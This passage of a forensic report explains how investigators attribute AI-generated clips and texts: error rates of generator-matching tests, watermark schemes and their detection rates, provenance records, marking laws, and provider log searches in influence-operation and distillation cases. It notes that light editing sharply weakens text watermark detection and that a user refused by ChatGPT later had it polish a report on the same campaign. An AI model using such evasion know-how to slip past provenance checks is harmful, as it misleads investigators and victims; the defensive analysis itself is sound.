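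| Test | Likelihood ratio | Probability from one acceptance alone | Probability if the other 199 fail | Left for the rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example (90% and 1%) | 90 | 27% | 56% | 13% |
| Firc and colleagues, familiar data | 193 | 44% | 48% | 40% |
| Firc and colleagues, unfamiliar data | 12 | 4.5% | 4.6% | 76% |

On familiar data, an acceptance is about twice as strong as evidence as it is in the example, but a rejection is very weak evidence because the test rejects four out of five true sources. On unfamiliar data, the only generator that passed would have a probability below 5% of being the source, and there would be a 76% chance that the test had rejected the true source.

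These figures are rough. The true-positive rates are averages over three training runs, with a spread of 5.5 percentage points on familiar data and 0.5 points on unfamiliar data. Moving the rates up or down by that much puts the probability after one acceptance between 36% and 50% on familiar data, and between 2.5% and 6.5% on unfamiliar data.

An even stricter threshold increases the ratios, but the test then finds few of the true sources. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the same baseline had true-positive rates of 4.42% on familiar data and 0.16% on unfamiliar data, which give ratios of 442 and 16.

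A ratio calculated from error rates at a threshold also discards information, because a clip that barely passes gets the same ratio of 193 as one that scores far higher. Calibrated likelihood ratios, as in voice comparison, would avoid this. The investigators could use them directly in the calculation for the 200 candidates, which works with any mixture of ratios and needs no threshold.

### A second test on the same features

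So far the investigators have run one test on every candidate. If they then test the best candidates more closely, they can multiply the likelihood ratios from the two tests only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. In that case, if the search and the second test each have a likelihood ratio of 90, the combined ratio is 8,100.

When Corvid 2.1 is the only generator to pass the first test, the probability that it made the clip is 56%. If it also passes a fully independent second test with the same error rates, the probability rises to 99%. If the second test just measures the same embeddings again, Corvid 2.1 will pass whether or not it made the clip, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 56%. Most real pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. For example, if the second test accepts 95% of the right generators and half of the wrong ones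 among those that passed the first, its likelihood ratio is only 1.9, and the probability rises to 71%.

A second test that accepts only 1% of wrong generators picked at random may still accept a large share of the wrong ones on a shortlist, because those are the most like the source. Investigators need to know that share, but developers usually publish the rate for generators picked at random. Investigators can estimate the share by running the search on clips of known origin, keeping the wrong generators that rank highest, and counting how many of them pass the second test.

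In 1992 the National Research Council advised using different DNA markers for the search and the match. That would deal with this problem, but it would also discard the evidence from the search. Balding and Donnelly thought the advice needlessly cautious, and for DNA they were probably right, since the extra markers are nearly independent of the first set. For generators, it is safer to count the search result once and add only what the second test contributes beyond it.

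### Examiners and ranked lists

People can make the two stages dependent even when the tests are independent. Fingerprint examiners, for example, work from the ranked lists that an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) returns. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested how the ranking affects examiners. As part of normal casework, they gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists, each requiring 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. Some lists contained the matching print, and the researchers varied its position between the top and the bottom.

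*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports that the matching print's position in the candidate list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be near the top, even when the right one was further down the same list. The software's scores made no difference, so hiding them but keeping the order would not have solved the problem.

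The false identifications have another possible explanation. The researchers moved the matching print, but if the other prints stayed in the software's order, those at the top also looked most like the mark. Examiners may have chosen them partly for that similarity, not just for their position. The errors with the matching print are better evidence that position had an effect, because that print was a true match wherever it appeared.

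The most famous error from such a list followed the Madrid train bombings of 2004. *A biased opinion*, a study of fingerprint matching, describes how an automated search for a print found on a bag of detonators returned a list that included Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An examiner declared a match, three FBI analysts confirmed it, and the authorities held Mayfield for two weeks. The print was not his, and Spanish police later found a better match in another man, Ouhnane Daoud.

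A large search tends to turn up innocent people with similar prints, so the examiners had a harder comparison than a randomly chosen suspect would have given them. The study suggests that knowing about Mayfield's Muslim faith and his defence of a known terrorist may have influenced the first decision. The three later analysts did not work blind, which may explain why they failed to correct it. Because they knew the earlier answers, the agreement of all four was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been.

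The study also tested whether evidence from another source can bias a comparison. Its 48 participants, students with some training in fingerprint matching, each judged 72 pairs of prints after seeing an invented DNA result. Those who had only two seconds per pair were more easily swayed by the DNA result. If the same bias affects comparisons of generators, an analyst who knows that a watermark check pointed to Corvid may be more likely to find a match in the sound, and the court would then count part of the watermark evidence twice.

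The evidence on experts is mixed. In one experiment the study reviews, six experts checked decisions they knew colleagues had made. They caught all nine false matches but repeated all six false exclusions. In another, five experts were told that a print they had previously matched was the mistaken match from the Madrid case, and four changed their minds. But an experiment with 70 experts found no clear difference between decisions in serious and minor cases. Experts can evidently resist some kinds of irrelevant information, but not reliably enough to make blinding unnecessary.

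### Safeguards for the investigators

The most useful safeguard is a second test that fails for different reasons. Another network trained on the same collection, or built on the same pretrained speech model, may make the same mistakes as the first. A watermark or the provider's records would be more independent, if either is available. If the investigators have only the sound of the clip, they should at least use a second network with different training data and measure how often both networks accept the same wrong generator.

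The person who runs the second test should not know which candidate came first in the search, what it scored or whom the police suspect. This knowledge doesn't affect the software, but it can influence the analysts, who choose the reference clips, the threshold and the audio settings, and decide whether to repeat a test after a disappointing result. They should make those choices before they test the questioned clip. A second analyst who checks the work should get the same files but not the first analyst's conclusion.

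The analyst should receive the candidates in random order and test all of them. If Corvid 2.1 comes first and passes, stopping there leaves the investigators with the 27% from the example. Testing the other 199 could raise this to 56% or turn up other generators that pass. The National Academies give similar advice for DNA, where a laboratory that collects samples from many possible suspects may be tempted to stop at the first match.

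Finally, the investigators can add candidates that they know are wrong. Corvid 2.2 cannot have made the clip if its developer released it a month after the councillor received the message, but it probably resembles Corvid 2.1 more than any unrelated generator does. The analyst should not know which candidate was planted. If Corvid 2.2 passes, the test can't support a claim about the exact version. If it fails, that proves little, because a wrong generator in the example fails 99% of the time. To learn how often its analysts accept a wrong candidate, a laboratory would need to plant such candidates in many cases, including some lists with no right answer.

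## Reading watermarks and provenance records

A developer can add an identifying mark to everything its generator produces, whereas a human voice carries no such mark. A sound comparison relies on unintended traces of how a model works. A watermark is a hidden signal that the provider adds on purpose, and a provenance record is signed information attached to the file. If only Corvid's website adds a mark, the mark can also distinguish the website's output from that of a private copy of the model, which a sound comparison can't do.

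### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random among likely tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "grey" and "overcast" are both likely and "sugary" is not. Readers rarely care which likely word appears, so a provider can use thousands of such choices to leave a pattern in the text.

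*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known method. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, which makes the model more likely to choose a green token when several would fit. When only one token makes sense, the model will usually choose it even if it is red. The lists change at every step, so the watermark doesn't favour the same tokens throughout the text.

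To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If the two lists are the same size, about half the tokens in an unmarked text will be green. The test measures how far the count exceeds half, in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. In a 200-token passage, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7, so 130 green tokens give a z of 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000. The shortest text that can reach that threshold has 16 tokens, all of them green.

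The script of the threat to the councillor might be 100 tokens long, and about 70 of them would have to be green for a clear result. Even that result would only identify the model that generated the script, which may not be the one that generated the speech.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a knockout tournament instead of lists. It draws several candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score in each round, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. A detector recalculates the scores from the finished text, and they are higher on average if the text has the watermark. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude, although InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes Claude's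 watermark as the green and red kind. When Google tried SynthID-Text on some Gemini traffic, users' ratings of quality did not differ significantly.

Neither method works well when the model has little choice of what to write. After "2 + 2 =" there is one good answer, and much computer code is nearly as constrained. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, the watermark can appear only in the corrections.

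### How reliable text detection is

OpenAI began adding a text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. The detector finds about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). A hit on an unedited passage therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 80. A miss has a ratio of 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2, which is moderate evidence that the text did not come from a marked OpenAI model.

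After someone changes a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 17% of watermarked texts. A hit still has a likelihood ratio of about 17, but a miss has a ratio of 0.84, which makes it almost useless as evidence. Investigators who don't know whether the text was edited should therefore give a miss very little weight.

Tamim and Khan (2026) reported worse results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each of three methods and ran the detectors on the unaltered texts. The detectors missed 21 of the 30 texts for the green and red method, 25 for a variant with fixed lists, and 24 for an open-source version of SynthID-Text. Yet an earlier study they cite found that SynthID-Text detected 99.8% of unaltered texts.

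Part of the gap comes from what counts as a miss. The SynthID detector has a middle band for uncertain results, and all 24 misses seem to have fallen in it, so the result was "can't tell" and not "unmarked". The samples were also small and came from fairly small models, not from any provider's live service. The same detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 texts that people had written and an unmarked model had reworded. An investigator can't safely borrow either set of figures for a real case, and should ask the provider for error rates on texts of the same length and type. (Whether such evidence meets a court's standards is a separate matter.)

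### Messages in images and sound

The text watermarks above show only whether a watermark is present, but those in images and recordings can also carry a message, such as a string of 64 bits. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes watermarks that identify the model, and *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) mentions ones that record the provider or the time of generation.

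A common image watermark design uses two neural networks trained together. An encoder embeds a bit string in an image by making small changes to the pixels, and a decoder tries to recover the string from the changed image. Developers train the pair to keep the changes invisible and the string readable, often compressing or blurring the image before it reaches the decoder. An audio watermark can work the same way, with inaudible changes to the waveform.

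Other designs add the mark during generation. Image models commonly start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so a provider can hide a pattern in the starting noise and later work backwards from the picture to find it. In the Stable Signature method, the developer instead adjusts the model so that every image it makes carries the same signature. The developer can do this before distributing the model, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out, so the method suits models whose weights are public. Every copy produces the same mark, so the mark can identify the model but not where somebody ran it.

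### Signed records

A provenance record contains information about a file rather than a signal in the sound or picture. It can include which tool made the file, when, and what edits followed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and records that follow it are also called Content Credentials.

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes how software checks a provenance record in two steps. The record contains a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents, and the software recalculates it to see whether the contents have changed. The software then checks that the record's signature belongs to a certificate from a trusted issuer. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the signer's private key.

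So a record has no threshold and practically no chance matches. It can also give far more detail than a watermark. But it is easy to lose, since a screenshot or an upload to a social platform may remove it, and a watermark often survives both. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a record and a watermark on the same image.

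A valid signature proves who signed the record, but the record may still contain false information. If Corvid's developer signed a record for the councillor's clip, investigators would have excellent evidence that the clip passed through the developer's system. But the messaging app may well have discarded the record, in which case investigators would need the original file to find it.

### Who marks what, and who can check

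SynthID is now a family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. Google announced the image version in August 2023. By May 2026, according to PPC Land, SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. Nvidia, OpenAI, Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs have also adopted it. Meta uses C2PA records and its own image watermark.

OpenAI held back from marking text for years. According to Search Engine Journal, almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark. The EU's AI Act changed that, and the main providers now offer the following.

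| Provider | Text | Images and sound | Who can run the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Watermark in supported Claude models, worldwide | C2PA records in supported files | Text: approved organisations. Files: anyone |
| Google | SynthID | SynthID | Images and video: anyone, through Gemini |
| OpenAI | textGrain in ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | SynthID and C2PA records in images; SynthID in supported audio | Images and audio: anyone. Text: researchers first |

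The details for Claude come from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Organisations that may apply to use Anthropic's text detector include police, regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes where textGrain applies. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, explains how anyone can check an image through Gemini.

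Public detectors are patchier than the table suggests. The news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies after new rules took effect in August 2026. Indicator reported in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that seven had no dedicated public detector, and that only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every image from that company's own tool. Scott Aaronson, who proposed one of the first watermarks for language models in 2022, said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

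An investigator also has to know which provider to ask. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies hosting the same open model, each with its own key and detector. A hit would identify the host as well as the model. But trying all 100 detectors would raise the chance of a false hit, as in any search. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, an unmarked text would have a 63% chance of at least one hit.

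### A code for every account

A provider could also give each account its own code. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, worked out the theory and tested it on images. When a user registers, the provider assigns a 64-bit code and embeds it in everything the user later generates. To trace an image, the provider decodes the embedded bits and compares them with every code in its database. If the closest code matches on enough bits, the provider attributes the image to the account with that code.

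The search can go wrong because an unmarked image also decodes to some string, and that string may happen to resemble somebody's code. With randomly chosen codes, each bit agrees with probability one half, like a coin toss. The chance that 56 or more of 64 bits agree is

p = [C(64,56) + C(64,57) + … + C(64,64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits agree. That is about 2.8 in 10 billion for one given code. Over s codes, the chance of at least one false match is

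1 − (1 − p)ˢ

which is about 3% for 100 million codes and 24% for a billion.

Jiang and colleagues require 90% agreement, or at least 58 of the 64 bits. Requiring two more matching bits makes false matches about 60 times rarer, but it also makes the system more likely to miss a damaged watermark. The last column of this table assumes that each watermark bit has a 10% chance of being misread after the image is processed.

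| Bits that must agree | False match, 100 million codes | False match, a billion codes | Damaged marks still matched to the right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 2.7% | 24% | 81% |
| 58 | 0.045% | 0.45% | 54% |
| 60 | 0.0004% | 0.004% | 22% |

The chance that a particular match is wrong differs from the chance of a false match somewhere in the database, because it also depends on how many of the images searched came from the service. For example, a platform might send the provider 1,000 suspicious images, 100 of which came from its service. If all the marks are intact, searching 100 million codes at the 56-bit threshold would find the 100 right accounts and about 25 wrong ones, so about 80% of the matches would be right. If only ten of the images came from the service, there would be ten true matches and about 27 false ones. At 58 bits, the provider should expect less than one false match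 in either case.

The provider can also search fewer accounts. If other evidence limits the search to a million, the chance of a false match at 56 bits falls to 0.03%.

Jiang and colleagues assigned codes to 100,000 simulated users and marked 100 images with each user's code. With unaltered images, attribution was at least 94% accurate for every user, and fewer than one user in 1,000 had a rate below 98%. Tests on 1,000 images that no AI had generated produced almost no false detections. Accuracy stayed high under ordinary JPEG compression and dropped sharply only at quality settings below 40, where the pictures looked noticeably worse. The images were small, at 128 pixels square.

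They also chose the codes to be as different as possible, instead of purely at random. The most similar codes agreed on about 50 bits, so no decoded string could agree with two codes on 58 bits each. At a threshold of 56, one damaged string could match two accounts.

The coin-toss calculation averages over all the ways of assigning codes, but a provider assigns them only once. In the experiments, some bits decoded from unmarked images came out as 1 more often than 0, or the reverse. False matches would then tend to fall on the same few users, whose codes resemble the decoder's usual output. This weakness matters more to the people accused than to the provider. A provider could find the affected accounts in advance by decoding many unmarked images, and give them new codes.

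User codes also reduce privacy, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that only the provider or a trusted authority should be able to look them up. Anthropic has ruled out such codes for Claude. Neither its text watermark nor the records it attaches to files contain anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. An investigator who finds either would have to identify the account another way, such as through the provider's own records.

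### What a hit proves

A hit shows that some or all of the content probably passed through the provider's system, but not that the system created it. People use Claude to translate, summarise and proofread, and a translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. Anthropic's detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. A C2PA record may be more informative if it lists the edits.

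The mark may also have reached the content indirectly, because a model trained on another model's marked output can pick up traces of the watermark. Tamim and Khan point out that a detector may then respond to text the original model never produced. If somebody had trained a model on clips from Corvid's website, a weak hit might come from that model's output. Somebody could also copy a mark deliberately to make content look like the work of an unrelated generator or user. Jiang and colleagues consider it hard to frame a particular user this way without inside access to the watermarking system, but they do not rule it out.

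These possibilities limit how strong the evidence from a match can be, however small the probability of coincidence. At 56 bits, a match with one given account has a likelihood ratio in the billions if coincidence is the only alternative. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that content from elsewhere carries that account's mark because somebody copied it, the ratio can't exceed a million. Nobody has good figures for how often copying happens, so an examiner who reports a ratio in the billions has accounted only for coincidence.

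### What a miss proves

A miss is informative only if the mark would probably have survived. If Corvid's website marks every clip, and 95% of the marks survive the messaging app, a miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 for the website versus a source that adds no mark. The miss counts against account 4417, but not against a copy of Corvid 2.1 on somebody's laptop, where the investigators would expect no mark. If the sound still matches Corvid 2.1 well, the miss makes a private copy more likely. The investigators can measure the survival rate by generating marked clips on the website and sending them through the app.

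They also need to check that the website was marking clips on the day in question. Anthropic has added watermarks to many Claude models released before August 2026, but text those models produced earlier has no watermark. For some older models, the watermark is unreliable under some settings. A detector for one company's watermark can't show that a person wrote a text, because another company's model may have written it.

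### The marking laws

Three sets of rules now require marks, and they differ in whether the mark must identify anyone.

| Rules | In force since | Content that needs a hidden mark | Must the mark name the provider? | Must it name the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Text, images, audio and video | No | No |
| California's SB 942 | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Yes | No |
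| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Yes, by name or code | No |

Article 50 requires providers to mark output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as artificial, but it does not prescribe a technique. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) describes an amendment that gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the EU market before August. Article 50 separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so, which someone sending an anonymous threat is unlikely to do.

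In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with more specific measures, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) covers. About 190 organisations had signed some part of it by the end of July. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part for providers, which includes a commitment to build a detector. A provider that hasn't signed must still make its output detectable, but its mark could comply with Article 50 by showing only that an AI system made the content, without identifying which one.

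SB 942 would help an investigator more. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users whose systems are accessible in California, and requires them to offer a free public detector. The hidden disclosure must convey, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. The detector must not reveal personal information found in the content. If the law covered Corvid's developer and the mark survived, the councillor could learn without a court order that version 2.1 had made the clip, but not who had asked for it.

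China requires two labels on AI-generated content. One must be visible or audible, such as a notice on an image or a spoken message or other sound in a recording. The other goes in the file's metadata and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage providers to add a hidden watermark but do not require one, so the only compulsory hidden label is the metadata, which is easily lost when somebody converts or re-saves the file.

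The reference number in China and the unique identifier in California don't name the user, but they could lead to the user if the provider keeps a log that links each one to an account.

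## Tracing an output to an account

If the councillor's clip carries no such number, Corvid's developer can still search its stored outputs for the clip. Investigators need these records because the clip's acoustic traces can hardly show which account made it. Every account on the website uses the same model, so two users who request the same words in the same voice get clips with the same traces. Unless the developer gives each account its own watermark, the likelihood ratio for one account against the other is about 1.

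### Searching the logs

The quickest search is for an identical file. The developer calculates the clip's hash and looks for the same hash in its records. This fails if the messaging app has compressed the clip, since any change to a file changes its hash. The developer then has to look for near copies. It could transcribe the clip, search its records for the same words, and compare the rhythm and loudness of any matches with those of the clip, since compression barely affects either. For a text, it could search for long runs of the same words, which survive light editing.

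Suppose the message reached the councillor at 18:10, and the search returns three accounts.

| Account | Record | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6033 | Generated a clip with the same words in a different voice | 16:55 |
| 4417 | Generated a clip with the same words, voice and timing | 17:42 |
| 5120 | Uploaded a copy of the clip and asked for a transcript | 20:05 |

The times rule out account 5120, because its user had the clip only after the councillor received it. That user may well be her assistant, so a search that mixed up uploads and outputs could lead the developer to accuse the victim. Account 4417 fits best, but the developer should read the rest of the session before naming it. The prompts might show the user trying several versions of the threat, and an uploaded recording might show whose voice the user cloned. Payment and network records could show whether the same person also controls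 6033, which looks like a first attempt.

### Exact matches and similar styles

How likely is it that two accounts independently produced the same text? That depends mostly on its length. Suppose the chance that a model repeats itself, given the same prompt, halves with every two tokens. A second user with the same prompt then has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of getting the same 100-token threat, or about one in a million billion. If a billion people tried, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about one in a million. For a ten-token comment the chance is 1 in 32, so a few dozen users with the same prompt would probably produce a coincidental match. (Some services let users switch off most of the randomness, and then the same prompt can give the same text at any length.)

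Coincidence is a minor worry with a long exact match. A more likely problem is that the user pasted in another person's text and asked the model to correct or translate it. The prompt usually shows this, and so does the publication date if the text was already public.

A match in style is much weaker evidence. Suppose the developer finds no copy of the threat, but the scripts in account 4417 contain an odd turn of phrase that also appears in the threat and in one account in 500. On a website with a million accounts, about 2,000 would contain it. The phrase would be useful evidence against Mr Hale if other evidence already pointed to him, but it can't identify him on its own. It is even weaker evidence if a language model wrote the scripts, because the style may be the model's rather than his.

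### Comments matched to posts

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has good examples of exact matches. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user had generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000. Six matches from the same batch are almost certainly not a coincidence, though one short tweet might match by chance.

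OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from ChatGPT to X. None of the X accounts declared a connection to Rybar, and some that posted the user's comments also seem to have posted material that didn't come from OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT user may have run all six accounts or supplied text to the people who did. The match is excellent evidence of where the text came from, but much weaker evidence of who controlled the accounts.

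The same report describes two near copies. One comes from a covert influence operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. An article about the case appeared online almost exactly as ChatGPT had produced it, except that the em dashes were gone. The other is an article published by a Ghanaian website, also with the dashes removed, which garbled a sentence. A search for identical files misses copies edited like this, even though nearly all the words are unchanged.

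In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of accounts, probably run from China, whose comments and images appeared on X. One of the X accounts had posted a ChatGPT-generated cartoon of President Trump. It had also posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between the two operations. That seems right, since anyone can repost an image.

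OpenAI was more willing to link another set of X accounts to the second group. These accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data, and none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. But they repeatedly amplified accounts in the second group, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were recent and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged the two sets "likely" to be one network. This behaviour is better evidence than a shared picture, though OpenAI gives no figure for how often unrelated fake accounts behave this way, and a commercial supplier of fake accounts could serve two clients at once. OpenAI was also the target of the false claims, so it had an interest in the outcome.

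### When no log exists

If somebody ran a copy of Corvid 2.1 on a laptop, the developer has no record of its outputs to search. OpenAI's February report describes a user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the status report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, next to memes that did not appear to come from its models. In other reports, the same user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines, but OpenAI could not confirm that these took place.

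The hashtag was rare, so it links the status report to the posts fairly well, but it doesn't show which model made the memes or who posted them. OpenAI found this campaign only because the user used ChatGPT for the paperwork.

Logs can also be missing because the user or the provider deleted them, or because a customer has a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude through a zero-retention service, so the content was hidden from Anthropic. Anthropic learned more about the platform partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through ordinary accounts.

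An unsuccessful search therefore means little until investigators know what the provider keeps. If Corvid's developer stores 90% of its outputs and the search finds 95% of stored clips, it will find about 86% of all the clips the website made. If the search finds no match, the likelihood ratio for the website against a private copy is about 0.14. For a customer with a zero-retention contract, the ratio is 1.

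### Several accounts, one operator

People who expect a provider to ban them often open more than one account. To link accounts, a provider looks for things that unrelated users rarely share, such as a payment card, a device, a narrow range of network addresses, unusual prompts, or activity that rises and falls at the same times.

These signals vary widely in strength. Two accounts that use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's network address, may have nothing else in common. Two that share a payment card probably belong to one person, household or company. The shared script makes 6033 interesting because few people would have written that threat independently an hour before it was sent.

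Errors add up when accounts are linked in a chain. One account might share a payment card with a second, which shares a device with a third, and so on. If each link is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a chain of ten links has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right. Providers can reduce the problem by requiring every account in a group to share several features with the others.

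Resellers make attribution harder. Someone who sells access to Claude may open thousands of accounts with the same cards and addresses, then use them to pass on requests from many customers. The shared cards and addresses correctly link the accounts to the reseller, but an investigator who stops there may attribute one customer's requests to another.

### The distillation campaigns

The best-known attribution of this kind is in Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence".

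| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence described for that laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

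For the campaigns in general, Anthropic also cites correlated IP addresses and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

Unlike the councillor's investigators, who had an output to trace, Anthropic started with suspicious accounts and wanted to know who was behind them and why. It inferred their purpose from the pattern of requests. One prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like someone collecting training data.

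Naming the laboratories depends mostly on request metadata, the information that travels with a request. Anthropic doesn't say which metadata it used. A staff member's email address would be strong evidence, while a time zone or a common piece of software would be weak. The timing adds less, because although MiniMax's operators redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during their campaign, any other laboratory copying Claude would have had the same reason to switch.

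The account and exchange counts are also less certain than the identities of the companies. In one case, according to the post, a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If those accounts are among the 24,000, most of the total belonged to a reseller, and the count of exchanges depends on how well Anthropic separated the reseller's customers. Separating them is difficult. According to the September report, Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

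By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories, again with high confidence. It put Alibaba's campaign at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. In a June letter to US senators, it had reported nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The two periods overlap, so either most of the traffic came after the letter or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Both are plausible, since the campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day.

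The accused companies have said little. When TechInformed covered the February post, none of the three had responded publicly or answered requests for comment. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had received no answer from Alibaba when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also named in September. Tian attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance.

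China's commerce ministry responded to the US government in September, just after a group of US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). A ministry spokesperson called the charges groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This response is a better answer to the charge that distillation is wrong than to the charge that particular companies opened fraudulent accounts to do it.

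### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check that six accounts posted the six tweets, as long as X has not removed them, but only OpenAI can see the log entry with the same words. X could add the accounts' login records, which OpenAI lacks and which might show whether one person ran all six.

Almost none of the evidence in the distillation cases is public. Anthropic's post describes kinds of evidence but includes none of it apart from one approximate prompt, although Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic disclosed more about a network of fake dating apps in its September report, which listed domains and a network address that other companies could look up in their own records.

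Agreement between organisations helps if they have separate evidence. OpenAI began one of its February investigations after a lead from Meta, which could see the Facebook pages involved and banned them. Without prompting from OpenAI, X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the stranger's tweet. The US agencies' advisory is harder to count as confirmation, because Anthropic shares its technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same records.

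Readers also have to interpret the companies' wording. OpenAI distinguishes accounts that "likely" originated in China from others that "very likely" originated in Russia, and says what it could not establish, such as which institution the second group of operators in the June report worked for. This is more careful than announcing a conclusive match, but neither company attaches a probability to these phrases or reports how often its past attributions proved wrong. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "high confidence" means 80% or 99%.

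Providers could measure how often their attributions are wrong. An outside auditor could open accounts, generate texts, post some of them after light editing, and ask the provider's team to find the source. Some of the texts should come from other companies' models, to see how often the team names an account when none of the provider's accounts produced the text. To test how well the team links accounts, the auditor could run several small groups of accounts and count how many groups the team wrongly merged. This test would not be as hard as tracing a determined state operator, but the resulting error rate would be better than none.

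### From the account to a person

A provider can suspend an account without knowing who uses it, as ElevenLabs did after the fake Biden robocall of January 2024. Accusing an account holder such as Mr Hale is harder, because his flatmate may know the password or a thief may have taken it.

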